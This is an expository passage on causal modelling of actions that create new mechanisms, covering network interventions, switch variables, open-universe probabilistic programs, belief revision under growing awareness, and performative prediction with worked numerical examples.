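In one model from network economics, changing existing variables does reproduce the effect of a new link, and one can calculate the necessary change in advance. Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2021), in *Structural Interventions in Networks*, study agents who each choose how much effort to put into an activity such as work or crime. They compare changing the agents' "characteristics", for example through a subsidy, with adding or removing links between them.

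Agent i has a characteristic θᵢ, which is the benefit they get from each unit of their own effort. An effort of aᵢ costs them aᵢ²/2. For each agent k they have a link with, they gain a further δaᵢaₖ, where δ is the strength of the interaction. An agent who chooses the best level of effort, given what the others do, therefore sets

aᵢ = θᵢ + δ × (the total effort of the agents linked to i)

The matrix G has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. In equilibrium, the list of efforts x satisfies x = θ + δGx. There is a unique equilibrium if δ is small enough for the network.

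Now suppose someone changes the links by a matrix C, which has a 1 for each new link and a −1 for each link that is cut. The new efforts y satisfy

y = θ + δ(G + C)y = (θ + δCy) + δGy

The last expression describes an equilibrium in the old network, but with characteristics θ + δCy instead of θ. Changing the links therefore has the same effect on everyone's effort as keeping the links and adding δCy to the characteristics. Only the agents who gain or lose a link need different characteristics. δCy depends on the new efforts y, but Sun and colleagues show how to calculate these from the original network, the original efforts and the planned change in links.

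The simplest example has two agents, an interaction strength of 0.5 and characteristics of (1, 1). Without a link between them, each agent's effort equals their characteristic, so the efforts are (1, 1). Adding a link makes each agent's effort 1 plus half of the other's, which gives (2, 2). The equivalent change in characteristics is 0.5 × (2, 2) = (1, 1). Raising both characteristics from 1 to 2 without adding a link also gives efforts of (2, 2).

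But the two changes are equivalent only for the original characteristics. Suppose the second agent's characteristic then rises by 1, for example because they get a better tool. The link and its substitute now have different results:

| Original characteristics | Efforts without a link | Efforts with a link | Efforts without a link, after raising both characteristics by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
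| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (2.67, 3.33) | (2, 3) |

With the link, the first agent works harder because the second does, which makes the second work harder still, whereas the first agent does not respond under the substitute. The first agent's effort depends on the second agent's characteristic only if there is a link, and no fixed change in characteristics can create that dependence. A new substitute that raised the characteristics by about (1.67, 1.33) would work in the new situation, but would stop working the next time a characteristic changed.

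The substitute is a prediction, unlike a match found after the fact. The modeller can make it because they already know how a link works. This knowledge must come from a source other than the two agents' behaviour before they are linked, such as similar agents who already have a link. Without a link, the two agents' efforts equal their characteristics whatever the value of δ.

The same method works for cutting links. Sun and colleagues use it to find the criminals whose removal would most reduce total crime in a network. Removing someone has the same effect on the others as lowering that person's characteristic until they choose to make no effort. For two linked agents with characteristics of (1, 1), lowering the second agent's characteristic to −0.5 results in efforts of (1, 0). The analysis assumes that people do not form or break links in response to changes in their characteristics. The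 computer scientists Eli Sherman and Ilya Shpitser have studied the related statistical problem of using data to estimate the effects of making or cutting links.

The network example suggests that an intervention should count as representing an action only if it matches the action in more than one situation. *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (Cohen, 2022) proposes a standard of this kind. It treats an action as a function that takes any state of the world to a new state. A model of the action is accurate if, for every starting state, carrying out the action and then describing the result gives the same answer as describing the starting state and then applying the model. The change in characteristics gives the same answer as adding the link if they start at (1, 1) but not if they start at (1, 2), so it does not represent the link.

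Cohen argues that existing causal frameworks do not specify which behaviours or physical changes count as interventions. His main example is a robot arm that sets up dominoes and then pushes one over. For any one arrangement, a graph can show which domino knocks over which. But pushing a different domino, or turning a single domino at a fork that leads into a loop, can reverse many of the arrows. No single graph easily covers all the arrangements the robot could build. In Cohen's framework, placing a domino is an ordinary change of state, but only because the state includes the position of every domino.

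## Enlarging the model so that the action becomes an ordinary intervention

A modeller can try Cohen's approach with any action that creates a mechanism, by enlarging the model until the action only sets the value of a variable in it. This is nearly always possible in principle, but it is harder to fill in the enlarged model well enough to predict what the action will do.

### Adding a switch variable

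The smallest enlargement adds a single switch variable, which is 0 while the new mechanism is absent and 1 once it is present. Suppose a farmer has found that each kilogram of fertiliser adds 0.4 kilograms to a plot's harvest, and is thinking of digging an irrigation channel. Let X be the amount of fertiliser, Y the extra harvest and P the switch for the channel. Leaving out noise, the expanded equation is

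Y = 0.4X + cPX

Without the channel, P = 0 and the equation reduces to Y = 0.4X, which is what the farmer has observed. With the channel, P = 1 and Y = (0.4 + c)X. Digging the channel is now the intervention do(P = 1). The same method works for a system with many equations, which the modeller writes so that they match the existing system when P = 0 and the changed system when P = 1.

The farmer still doesn't know c. If water helps the plants take up fertiliser, c might be 0.3, and 10 kilograms of fertiliser would add 7 kilograms to the harvest instead of 4. If the water washes the fertiliser away, c might be −0.3, and the same 10 kilograms would add only 1. Every past plot had P = 0, so cPX was zero and the past harvests are equally probable whatever the value of c. By Bayes' theorem, a farmer who starts out thinking c is about 0.3, give or take 0.2, should think exactly the same after a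 million harvests without a channel.

Past harvests could help if the farmer assumed that c was related to the existing coefficient. For example, assuming that irrigation doubles the effect of fertiliser would make c 0.4. But harvests from dry plots cannot test that assumption.

The form of the new term is as uncertain as its size. The channel might add a fixed amount to every harvest, which would make the term cP instead of cPX. It might also affect variables that seem to have nothing to do with farming. To predict the effects of the Malaysian irrigation project, a modeller would have had to draw arrows from the switch to wages, harvest bonuses and feasts.

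A switch works well when somebody already knows the new mechanism. In the heated room, let T be the timer's setting, and let P be 1 if the outdoor sensor controls the unit. Then

H = (1 − P)T + P(20 − O)

A householder who has tested the sensor can use this equation to predict that do(P = 1) will keep the room at 20 degrees. If comparable farms nearby already have channels, P varies in their data, so the farmer can estimate c like any other coefficient. But a farmer who chooses c only after seeing the first irrigated harvest has not predicted that harvest, just as Jørgensen and colleagues do not predict a known result when they construct interventions to match it.

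Using switches also limits the model to devices that someone has thought of in advance. Twenty possible devices need 20 switches, which have 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of settings. The devices may interact, so knowing what each one does alone may not be enough to predict what they do together.

### Describing the system in finer detail

A physicist might object that the farmer creates nothing fundamentally new by digging a channel. Digging moves soil, but soil and water obey the same laws as before. In a model that listed the position and velocity of every particle, the laws would determine how each state leads to the next, and building a device would only change the state.

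This is correct, and can be useful even at a level far coarser than particles. Suppose the heated room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. A stove that gives off 400 watts will then warm the room by 400/100 = 4 degrees. The householder can work this out before buying the stove, even if no house in the area has ever had one. The calculation combines a known property of the room with a known property of the stove to get the coefficient that a switch variable leaves unspecified. Forecasters sometimes predict demand for a new product from its known attributes in a similar way.

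The method depends on components that keep behaving the same way when people combine them, which is what Cartwright means by stable capacities. Stoves and planets meet this condition fairly well, but the Malaysian landowners did not, because their generosity towards labourers depended on how much they needed their labour.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. A device with 300 parts, each with two possible positions, has 2³⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Simulating one known arrangement may be easy, but a planner who is unsure of the arrangement has to consider many. *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (2026) describes this problem for a robot looking for several objects in a cluttered office or laboratory. The space of its possible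 beliefs grows exponentially with the number of objects. If each of ten objects could be in any of ten places, there are ten billion possible arrangements.

Even with unlimited computing power, a simulation would still need the design as an input, because the laws of electricity are the same whether the electrician connects the sensor correctly or crosses the wires so that heating rises with the outdoor temperature. If the electrician has not yet decided what to build, there is no design to enter. A model that predicted the design from physical laws alone would have to include the electrician's brain and everything that might influence it.

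People also ask about an action's effects in high-level terms. The variables in a particle simulation do not include debts, harvests or comfortable rooms, so somebody has to specify which arrangements of particles count as each. The action also has to be translated into physical terms, and "installing a stove" covers a vast number of physical changes, some of which fill the room with smoke. As with the two kinds of cholesterol, different ways of making the same high-level change can have different effects, and the physical laws do not determine which way the householder will choose.

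### Letting the model generate new objects

A model doesn't have to list every object in advance. A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, and each run produces one possible world. One of those choices can be how many objects the world contains. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for writing such programs. A single BLOG program can define a probability distribution over worlds with different numbers of objects, with no upper limit on the number. Such models are called open-universe models.

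The standard illustration is an urn containing an unknown number of balls. *The BLOG Language Reference* (Li and Russell, 2014) gives a version in which the program first chooses a number of balls from 1 to 4, each with probability 0.25, and makes each ball blue with probability 0.5 and green otherwise. It then draws a ball eight times, returning it each time, and reports the colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. A world with only one ball, which is blue and is reported as blue on all eight draws, has probability 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or about 0.021.

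The program can also infer from observations how many objects exist. If the eight reports alternate between blue and green, the probability that there is only one ball falls from 25 per cent to about 8 per cent, and the probability that there are four rises to about 34 per cent.

Objects can also generate other objects. Milch (2007), in *Introduction to BLOG Syntax*, gives the example of aircraft on a radar screen. The program samples the number of aircraft and then, at each time step, moves each aircraft and samples whether it produces a blip. The chance of a blip depends on the aircraft's position and velocity, so what exists at one time depends on the properties of what existed earlier.

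A modeller could use this approach to include a stove that nobody has yet bought:

1. Draw the outdoor temperature O and the heating H as before.
2. If the previous winter's average indoor temperature was below 15 degrees, add a stove with probability 0.1.
3. For each stove, draw an output from a distribution with a mean of 4 degrees.
4. Set the indoor temperature to O + H plus the total output of the stoves.

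In some runs of the program, a stove appears and begins to affect the indoor temperature, so the program represents both the new object and the new dependence. Buying a stove is an ordinary intervention that sets the number of stoves to 1, and its predicted effect is 4 degrees on average.

But the modeller first had to give the program the category of stoves, the fact that they have outputs, the rule that outputs add up, and a distribution of likely sizes. BLOG makes this requirement explicit. Milch explains that every object must either exist in all possible worlds or come from a statement that generates objects of a declared type. The program above can therefore produce a tenth stove but not an outdoor sensor, because it declares no such type.

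Research on robot planning has the same limitation. *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (2018) allows for objects the robot does not know in advance, but assumes the robot knows all the object types and their properties. Conventional planning models require even more. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) points out that they need a full list of possible states, actions and observations, which limits them to "closed-domain" problems.

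*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) shows how interventions work when a model has infinitely many variables. One variable might be the position of the 77th aircraft, which has the value "undefined" if there are fewer than 77. Adding an aircraft is then an ordinary do-intervention that changes some values from "undefined" to numbers. We can use the model to answer questions such as whether, with five more aircraft, at least two would have been dangerously close together.

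However, it can be impossible to tell what affects what in such a model. One variable influences another if changing the first would change the second under at least one set of interventions on the rest. With infinitely many variables, there are infinitely many such sets to consider. Ibeling and Icard note that for rich probabilistic programs, there may be no procedure that can always determine whether one variable influences another. A modeller could therefore write a program that generates a new device and still have no general way to tell whether the device can affect a particular variable.

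Ordinary calculations also take a lot of computation. In *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, Arora, Braz and colleagues (2012) reported that general-purpose inference methods for open-universe models were far less efficient than methods for more restricted models, and developed a new method to reduce the gap.

A modeller who is unsure which dependences will exist can also assign probabilities to whole causal structures. The three variables of the heated room allow 25 causal graphs without loops, and ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. To account for a controller added in the future, the modeller needs probabilities for changes from one graph to another, and past data can inform these only if future mechanisms resemble past ones.

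A prior over every program in a general-purpose language would include any mechanism that a computer could simulate. But many of those programs would make the same predictions about everything observed so far and different predictions about what happens once somebody builds the device. The prior would determine their relative probabilities, just as the farmer's prior determined c. One common choice halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length, which favours simple mechanisms even though the engineer may build a complicated one.

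*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) instead constructs a probabilistic model when a situation calls for one, which avoids having to maintain a single model of everything. The knowledge about the new device then has to come from whoever or whatever constructs the model.

### Revising beliefs after a surprise

If nobody anticipated the new mechanism, the remaining option is to enlarge the model after the mechanism appears. Standard Bayesian updating cannot do this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the person has already considered. In *Modeling uncertainty, unawareness, and underspecification among Structural Causal Models*, Snider and Franke therefore represent uncertainty about a causal fact, to which a person assigns a probability, separately from unawareness of a fact the person has never considered.

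The best-known rule for revising probabilities after becoming aware of new possibilities is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed in *Reverse Bayesianism*. The probabilities of the old possibilities shrink in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose a commuter assigns a 0.6 probability to the bus being the fastest way to work tomorrow and 0.4 to the train. A tram line then opens, and the commuter gives the tram a 0.2 probability of being fastest. The other two share the remaining 0.8, so the bus gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the train gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which leaves the bus one and a half times as likely as the train to be fastest, as before.

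Karni and Vierø build the set of possible states from actions and consequences. Each state specifies what consequence every available action would have. With two actions and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, while discovering a third action instead raises it to 2³ = 8. Their examples include Columbus, who could not have listed finding a new continent as a possible consequence of his voyage, and the invention of sound recording, which made it possible to replay sounds.

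Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. The main one for new consequences is that if two bets differ only in what they pay in the old states, discovering the new consequence does not change which of them a person prefers. The rule does not determine the probability of the new possibility, so the commuter's 0.2 has to come from somewhere else. They reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not determine a person's initial probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the rule as a standard of consistency, but it does not help anyone forecast the effect of the tram.

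The preserved ratio is a more serious problem when the mechanism is new. Keeping it makes sense if the tram is equally likely to be fastest on days when the bus would otherwise have been fastest and on days when the train would have been. But if the tram takes over a lane that the buses used, the commuter might still give the tram 0.2 but give the bus only 0.2 and the train 0.6. The ratio of bus to train would then fall from 3:2 to 1:3, which would not be a mistake, because the tram has changed how the bus system works.

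*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) formalises a principle of the philosopher Jon Williamson that helps explain the difference. If a modeller adds variables to a causal network and none of them causes any of the old variables, the probabilities of the old variables should stay the same. An app that displays bus times without affecting the buses would satisfy this condition, but the tram does not, because it affects the buses' speed.

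Karni and Vierø apply their rule both to inventions and to discoveries about how the world already worked. In one example of a discovery, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that the water gave mosquitoes that carried yellow fever a place to breed. There is less reason to expect old ratios to survive the opening of a tram line than the discovery of such a connection, because the tram line changes the world and not only what a person believes about it.

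*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, argues that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality even for discoveries. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish refining the old possibilities from adding to them. Someone wondering whether tonight's film will be in French or German might realise that the language could be easy or difficult, which splits each existing possibility in two. Or they might realise that the film could be a drama, when they had considered only thrillers and comedies. Steele and Stefánsson say that in both cases the person replaces the old set of possibilities with a new one, and their understanding of how propositions relate may change. There is then no clear way to separate the beliefs that the discovery affects from those it leaves alone.

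In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) asks why people should keep their old probability ratios after finding that the basis for them was incomplete. He also shows that slight doubt about the old probabilities can make a person appear to break the rule of keeping those ratios. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that the odds between two events are even and 10 per cent confident that they are 2:1, and always acts on the most probable view. After a discovery, the first view might split into ten versions with a probability of 9 per cent each, while the second remains whole at 10 per cent. The person then switches to odds of 2:1, although every version keeps its original odds. Someone who averaged all the views instead would keep the same odds as before.

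Other work modifies the rule or confines it to part of the process. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that previously seemed possible. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates the effect of greater awareness from that of ordinary learning, which can happen at the same time. For example, a commuter who learns that a tram will be built might also take this as evidence that the buses had always been slow. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that a theory must explain how the set of possibilities changes before it explains how to assign probabilities to that set.

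de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary Bayesianism, on which becoming aware of something only refines a possibility that was there all along. Critics object that this requires a catch-all such as "something else". Schipper illustrates how a catch-all works with an urn in which red has a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4 and any new colour 1/4. When a green ball appears, the quarter set aside for new colours is split between green and colours still unseen. This works well for balls, because a green ball doesn't repaint the red ones. A commuter who had set aside 0.2 for "some other way to travel" would have been ready for the tram, but not for its effect on the buses.

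### Replacing a causal model that has failed

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, apply the idea of learning after surprise to causal models. Their agent assigns probabilities to causal models and chooses the action with the best expected result, including the value of what it might learn. It then observes what happens. If the observation is impossible under every model that the agent gave positive probability, the agent cannot update by ordinary conditional probability, because that would require dividing zero by zero.

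They avoid this with a conditional probability system, which specifies probabilities for every set of models that might remain, including sets that initially had zero probability. For instance, an agent might be certain of model A but would assign 0.7 to B and 0.3 to C if the evidence ruled out A. The probabilities must also be consistent with each other. If evidence has narrowed the models to a set F, the probability of any part of a smaller set F′ within F must equal the probability of F′ times the probability of that part given F′. The agent doesn't need to be aware of its fallback beliefs, which only describe how it would react to the evidence.

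Their main example is an often-repeated anecdote from colonial India, in which a British governor offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more of them. In the formal version, the bounty B is 0 or 1, and people hunt snakes (N = 1) if there is a bounty. The governor believes that the snake population is

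S = 1 − N

The governor's payoff is −2S, minus 1 for the cost of a bounty. Without a bounty, there is one unit of snakes and the payoff is −2. The governor expects the bounty to reduce the population to 0 and improve the payoff to −1. But the bounty also leads people to breed snakes (R = 1), and the true equation is

S = 1 − N + 2R

The population therefore rises to 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, and the payoff falls to −5. This outcome was impossible under the governor's model, so the governor adopts the fallback, which happens to be the true model, and withdraws the bounty.

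The recovery is so quick because Halpern and colleagues put the true model into the governor's fallback beliefs. A real governor would see the number of snakes rise and would have to think of breeding as an explanation. The population in the model also doesn't depend on earlier periods, so it returns to 1 as soon as the bounty ends. In another common version of the story, the breeders release their now worthless snakes when the bounty ends.

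A false model can also survive indefinitely. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise without it. Each sunrise is consistent with their belief. Only skipping the ritual could show them they are wrong, and their belief gives them a strong reason not to skip it. This is a steady state, in which the agent's best action, given its beliefs, never produces evidence that would change them. Similarly, if the farmer is certain that a channel would ruin the soil, P will stay at 0 and no harvest will ever reveal c.

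If there is no randomness and the agent's initial set of models includes the true one, Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent always reaches a steady state, though not necessarily a correct one, because each change of belief eliminates at least one of finitely many models. With randomness, the agent may never reach a steady state. Suppose an agent believes that one of two options, left or right, succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is better. In fact, both succeed 50 per cent of the time. After 50 successes in 100 attempts on the right, the evidence favours "left is better" by a factor of about 1.8 million. The agent switches to the left, sees the same success rate there, eventually switches back, and continues alternating forever. No single result is impossible under either model, so the agent never has a reason to abandon both.

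All these results assume that the true causal model never changes. In the cobra example, breeding depends on the bounty in the true model even before anyone offers one. The bounty is therefore already a switch variable, and the governor's mistake is to leave out a mechanism that the true model contains.

The assumption matters because the agent permanently discards any model that could not have produced what it observes. Suppose an agent in a world without randomness presses a button that nobody has connected to a lamp. The lamp stays dark, so the agent discards every model in which pressing the button lights it. An electrician then connects the two, and the next press lights the lamp. The agent must now discard every model in which the button does nothing, which leaves no models. The agent can avoid this if some of its models include the switch variable, here whether the button is connected,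 but somebody has to think of that variable before the first press.

Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that knows it may be unaware of something. For each action a, the agent estimates the probability ξ(a) of a result that none of its models can explain, and it assigns a value v* to such a surprise. The value of the action is then

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the action's value if there is no surprise)

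Suppose the farmer values the channel at 10 if nothing surprising happens and sets v* at −50. Leaving the field alone is worth 6 and carries no chance of surprise. If the chance of a surprise from digging is 10 per cent, the channel is worth −5 + 9 = 4, and the farmer should leave the field alone. If the chance is 5 per cent, it is worth −2.5 + 9.5 = 7, and the farmer should dig. The farmer's causal models determine neither the chance of a surprise nor how bad it would be, since a surprise is by definition something none of them can explain.

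## Predictions and beliefs that change the system they describe

Unlike a tram line, a forecast can change what people do without anyone building anything. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that sends drivers leaving a concert down a small country road. If enough of them believe the prediction that this is the fastest route, they block the road and make the prediction false.

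Researchers call a prediction performative if making it influences the outcome it concerns. Some performative predictions help bring about what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of doctors who withdraw life-saving treatment because a patient's predicted risk of death is high, after which the patient dies. Other predictions help prevent the outcome, as when a hospital responds to a high predicted risk of readmission by arranging follow-up care that keeps the patient well. Accuracy is a poor guide to the value of either prediction. The first looks accurate even if the patient would have survived with treatment, and the second looks inaccurate because the follow-up care worked.

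In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from this kind of feedback that economic theory and statistics alone could never be enough to forecast the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the first formal reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true despite its own influence. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and the actual share depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 0 per cent, the actual share cannot be lower, and if the forecast is 100 per cent, it cannot be higher. If the actual share changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must therefore match the share it produces. The same reasoning applies to predictions by a bank or an AI system if people act on them.

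### Retraining

A forecaster who knows that a correct forecast exists, but not what it is, can sometimes find it by repeatedly forecasting the last outcome. Suppose a town publishes a forecast F of attendance at its summer festival, in thousands. People enjoy a crowd, so a higher forecast attracts more visitors, and average attendance is 10 + 0.5F. A forecast of 20 would be correct, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, but the town does not know the formula, so it forecasts the attendance at the previous festival. Ignoring random variation, a first forecast of 0 leads to an attendance of 10, a forecast of 10 leads to 15, and a forecast of 15 leads to 17.5. The distance from 20 halves each time, so the forecasts converge on the correct one.

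If the effect of the forecast were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the same procedure would give forecasts of 0, 10, 22 and 36.4, and they would keep rising. The equation F = 10 + 1.2F has a solution, F = −50, but attendance cannot be negative, and each new forecast is further from −50 than the last. A real town would eventually run out of room, so the effect could not stay at 1.2.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper that is also called *Performative Prediction*, generalise this to machine learning. A predictor has parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly it does on a data point z. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution of data D(θ) that results from putting that predictor into use. The performative risk is a predictor's expected loss on the data that it brings about:

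PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other predictor on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

The stable and optimal predictors can differ. Suppose, adapting an example from Perdomo and colleagues, that a coin comes up heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2q when the published forecast is q. The only stable forecast is 0.75, which is also correct, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. If the forecaster publishes 0.833, the probability of heads rises to 0.767. This forecast is wrong, but its expected squared error is only 0.183, because the coin has become more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. In the festival example, the forecast does not affect how much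 attendance varies around its average, so steering has no benefit and 20 is both stable and optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. Changing the parameters by a distance d moves the distribution of data by at most εd. This second distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
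- The loss is β-smooth. Moving a data point by a distance d changes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ by at most βd, and the same limit applies to moving the parameters.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex. As a function of θ, it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable predictor, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. To see why, take two predictors θ and φ. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the predictors that retraining produces from them, and let d be the distance between G(θ) and G(φ).

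1. On the data that θ brings about, G(θ) minimises the expected loss. G(φ) is a distance d away from this minimum, so by strong convexity the gradient there is at least γd.
2. On the data that φ brings about, G(φ) is itself the minimum, so the gradient there is zero (if the minimum is not at the edge of the allowed range).
3. The whole gradient in step 1 must therefore come from the difference between the two sets of data. By smoothness and sensitivity, it is at most βε|θ − φ|.
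4. So γd ≤ βε|θ − φ|, which means that d ≤ (εβ/γ)|θ − φ|.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two predictors by at most that ratio. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then leaves exactly one predictor unchanged, and repeated retraining converges to it. For the festival with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time. With an effect of 1.2, the ratio is 1.2 and the condition fails.

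Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. No forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In another, the loss βyθ is linear in θ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. Retraining sets θ to −1 when y is positive and to 1 when y is negative, so θ keeps alternating between the two values however small ε is.

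When the three conditions hold, stable and optimal predictors are usually close together. If moving a data point by a distance d changes the loss by at most Ld, the two predictors are at most 2Lε/γ apart. A forecaster with weak influence therefore loses little by using a stable predictor instead of an optimal one.

### The first publication

Once the town knows that attendance is 10 + 0.5F, publishing a forecast of 20 is the ordinary intervention do(F = 20). Perdomo and colleagues similarly interpret D(θ) as the distribution that results from a do-intervention setting the parameters to θ. The map D has to stay fixed.

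The first forecast the town ever publishes is different. Until then there was no forecast for attendance to depend on, so publishing one creates a mechanism under the definition used here. Suppose 12 thousand people came on average in the years without a forecast. This is not the 10 thousand who would come if the town published a forecast of 0, since a forecast of an empty festival would put people off. With a switch variable D that is 1 if the town publishes a forecast, average attendance is

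12(1 − D) + D(10 + 0.5F)

D was 0 in all the earlier years, so the data from those years can be used to estimate the 12 but would be equally probable for any values of the 10 and the 0.5. Similarly, harvests from dry plots could not be used to estimate the effect of an irrigation channel.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) introduces a variable of this kind and notes that Perdomo and colleagues consider only the case D = 1. Their framework can therefore compare one published predictor with another, but it cannot express the effect of introducing a predictor where there was none.

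Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. A statistician who kept forecasts private for 20 years would learn how accurate private forecasts are, but nothing about how people would respond to public ones.

The town can learn quickly once it publishes its forecasts. If a forecast of 0 is followed by an attendance of 10, and a forecast of 10 by an attendance of 15, a straight line through the two results implies that a forecast of 20 would be followed by an attendance of 20, so 20 is the correct forecast. The town could then skip the rest of the retraining, provided that the relationship between forecast and attendance is a straight line and that chance had little effect on either year's attendance.

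Predictions can also create causal links between variables already in a model. Suppose a bank that charges every borrower the same interest rate starts basing the rate on each applicant's predicted risk of default. If the prediction uses postcodes, a borrower's postcode now affects their rate. If high rates cause defaults, living in a certain postcode now makes people more likely to default, even if postcodes and defaults were previously only correlated.

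The assumption that the map stays fixed can fail after publication too. If the festival forecasts were badly wrong several years in a row, people might stop believing them, and the effect of 0.5 would shrink towards zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list extensions of the framework that allow for lost trust, competing forecasters and responses that build up over time. Each requires the modeller to know what form the change takes.

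### Learning from past predictions

A bank that has used predictions for years has the data that the town lacked, but it may still be unable to work out how the predictions affect losses. Suppose the expected loss on a loan is 2x + 0.5p, where x is the applicant's existing debt and p is the predicted loss, which affects the actual loss by raising the interest rate. If the bank always predicts p = 4x, the actual average loss is 2x + 0.5 × 4x = 4x, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

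The bank's records fit the true formula exactly. They also exactly fit the formula 4x, in which predictions have no effect, and the formula p, in which debt affects losses only through predictions. The three formulas give different results only under a different predictor. If the bank began to predict p = 2x, the true average loss would fall to 3x, while the other two formulas would give 4x and 2x.

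*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that this problem arises whenever each person's prediction is a fixed function of their recorded features. The effect of predictions then cannot be identified from the data without further assumptions. The paper also describes three situations in which the effect can be identified.

The most reliable way to measure how predictions affect outcomes is to add randomness to the predictions. If a bank adds a random amount to each prediction, it can compare applicants who have the same debt but received different predictions. This comparison shows only the effects of predictions within the range that the randomness covers. Some organisations already add noise to protect people's privacy, but regulators do not let lenders assign interest rates at random.

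The effect of predictions can also be found if the predictor is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. If the bank predicts p = 4x + x² for a borrower with debt x, the average loss is 2x + 0.5p = 4x + 0.5x². A bank that knows the direct effect of debt on losses is linear can attribute the x² term to its predictions. The coefficient of x² is 0.5 in the losses and 1 in the predictions, so the effect of predictions must be 0.5. If the direct effect of debt were also curved, this reasoning would give the wrong answer.

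Many predictors sort people into a few categories, such as high and low risk. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are almost identical, so a jump in losses at the cut-off must be due to the prediction. Extending this result to applicants far from the cut-off requires assuming that the effects of the features and the prediction are additive.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the idea on US census income data, using real people's features but simulating the outcomes, including the effect of predictions. They trained a model to predict the outcome from the features and the earlier prediction, and tested it on outcomes under a new predictor. With 200,000 training examples and a fixed linear predictor, including the earlier prediction made the results worse, because the model attributed the whole outcome to that prediction, like the formula p in the bank example. Under each of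 the three favourable conditions, the model did as well as one trained directly on data from the new predictor, and even a small amount of randomness was enough. With 5,000 examples, the errors grew as the new predictor moved further from the old one, and the researchers recommend changing predictors in small steps.

Because these tests use simulated outcomes, they can show only that the method works when its assumptions hold. Those assumptions exclude some common cases. The method assumes that a prediction affects only the person it concerns, which is false of the navigation app, since each driver's route affects everyone else's journey. It also assumes that people do not change their features in response to the predictor, as borrowers do when they change their payment habits to improve a credit score. The bank must also have recorded its past predictions, which few standard datasets include.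 None of these methods can be used before the first predictor is in use, because there are no past predictions to learn from.

### Forecasting each response separately

Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified Covid-19 example in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. If the forecast is above one half, there is no outbreak, so only a forecast of 0 would have been correct. If the forecast is one half or lower, there is an outbreak, so only a forecast of 1 would have been correct. The argument from 1954 does not apply because the outcome jumps when the forecast passes one half.

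The forecaster can avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each response, giving an outbreak a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Policymakers read both, choose distancing and prevent the outbreak, and both forecasts are correct.

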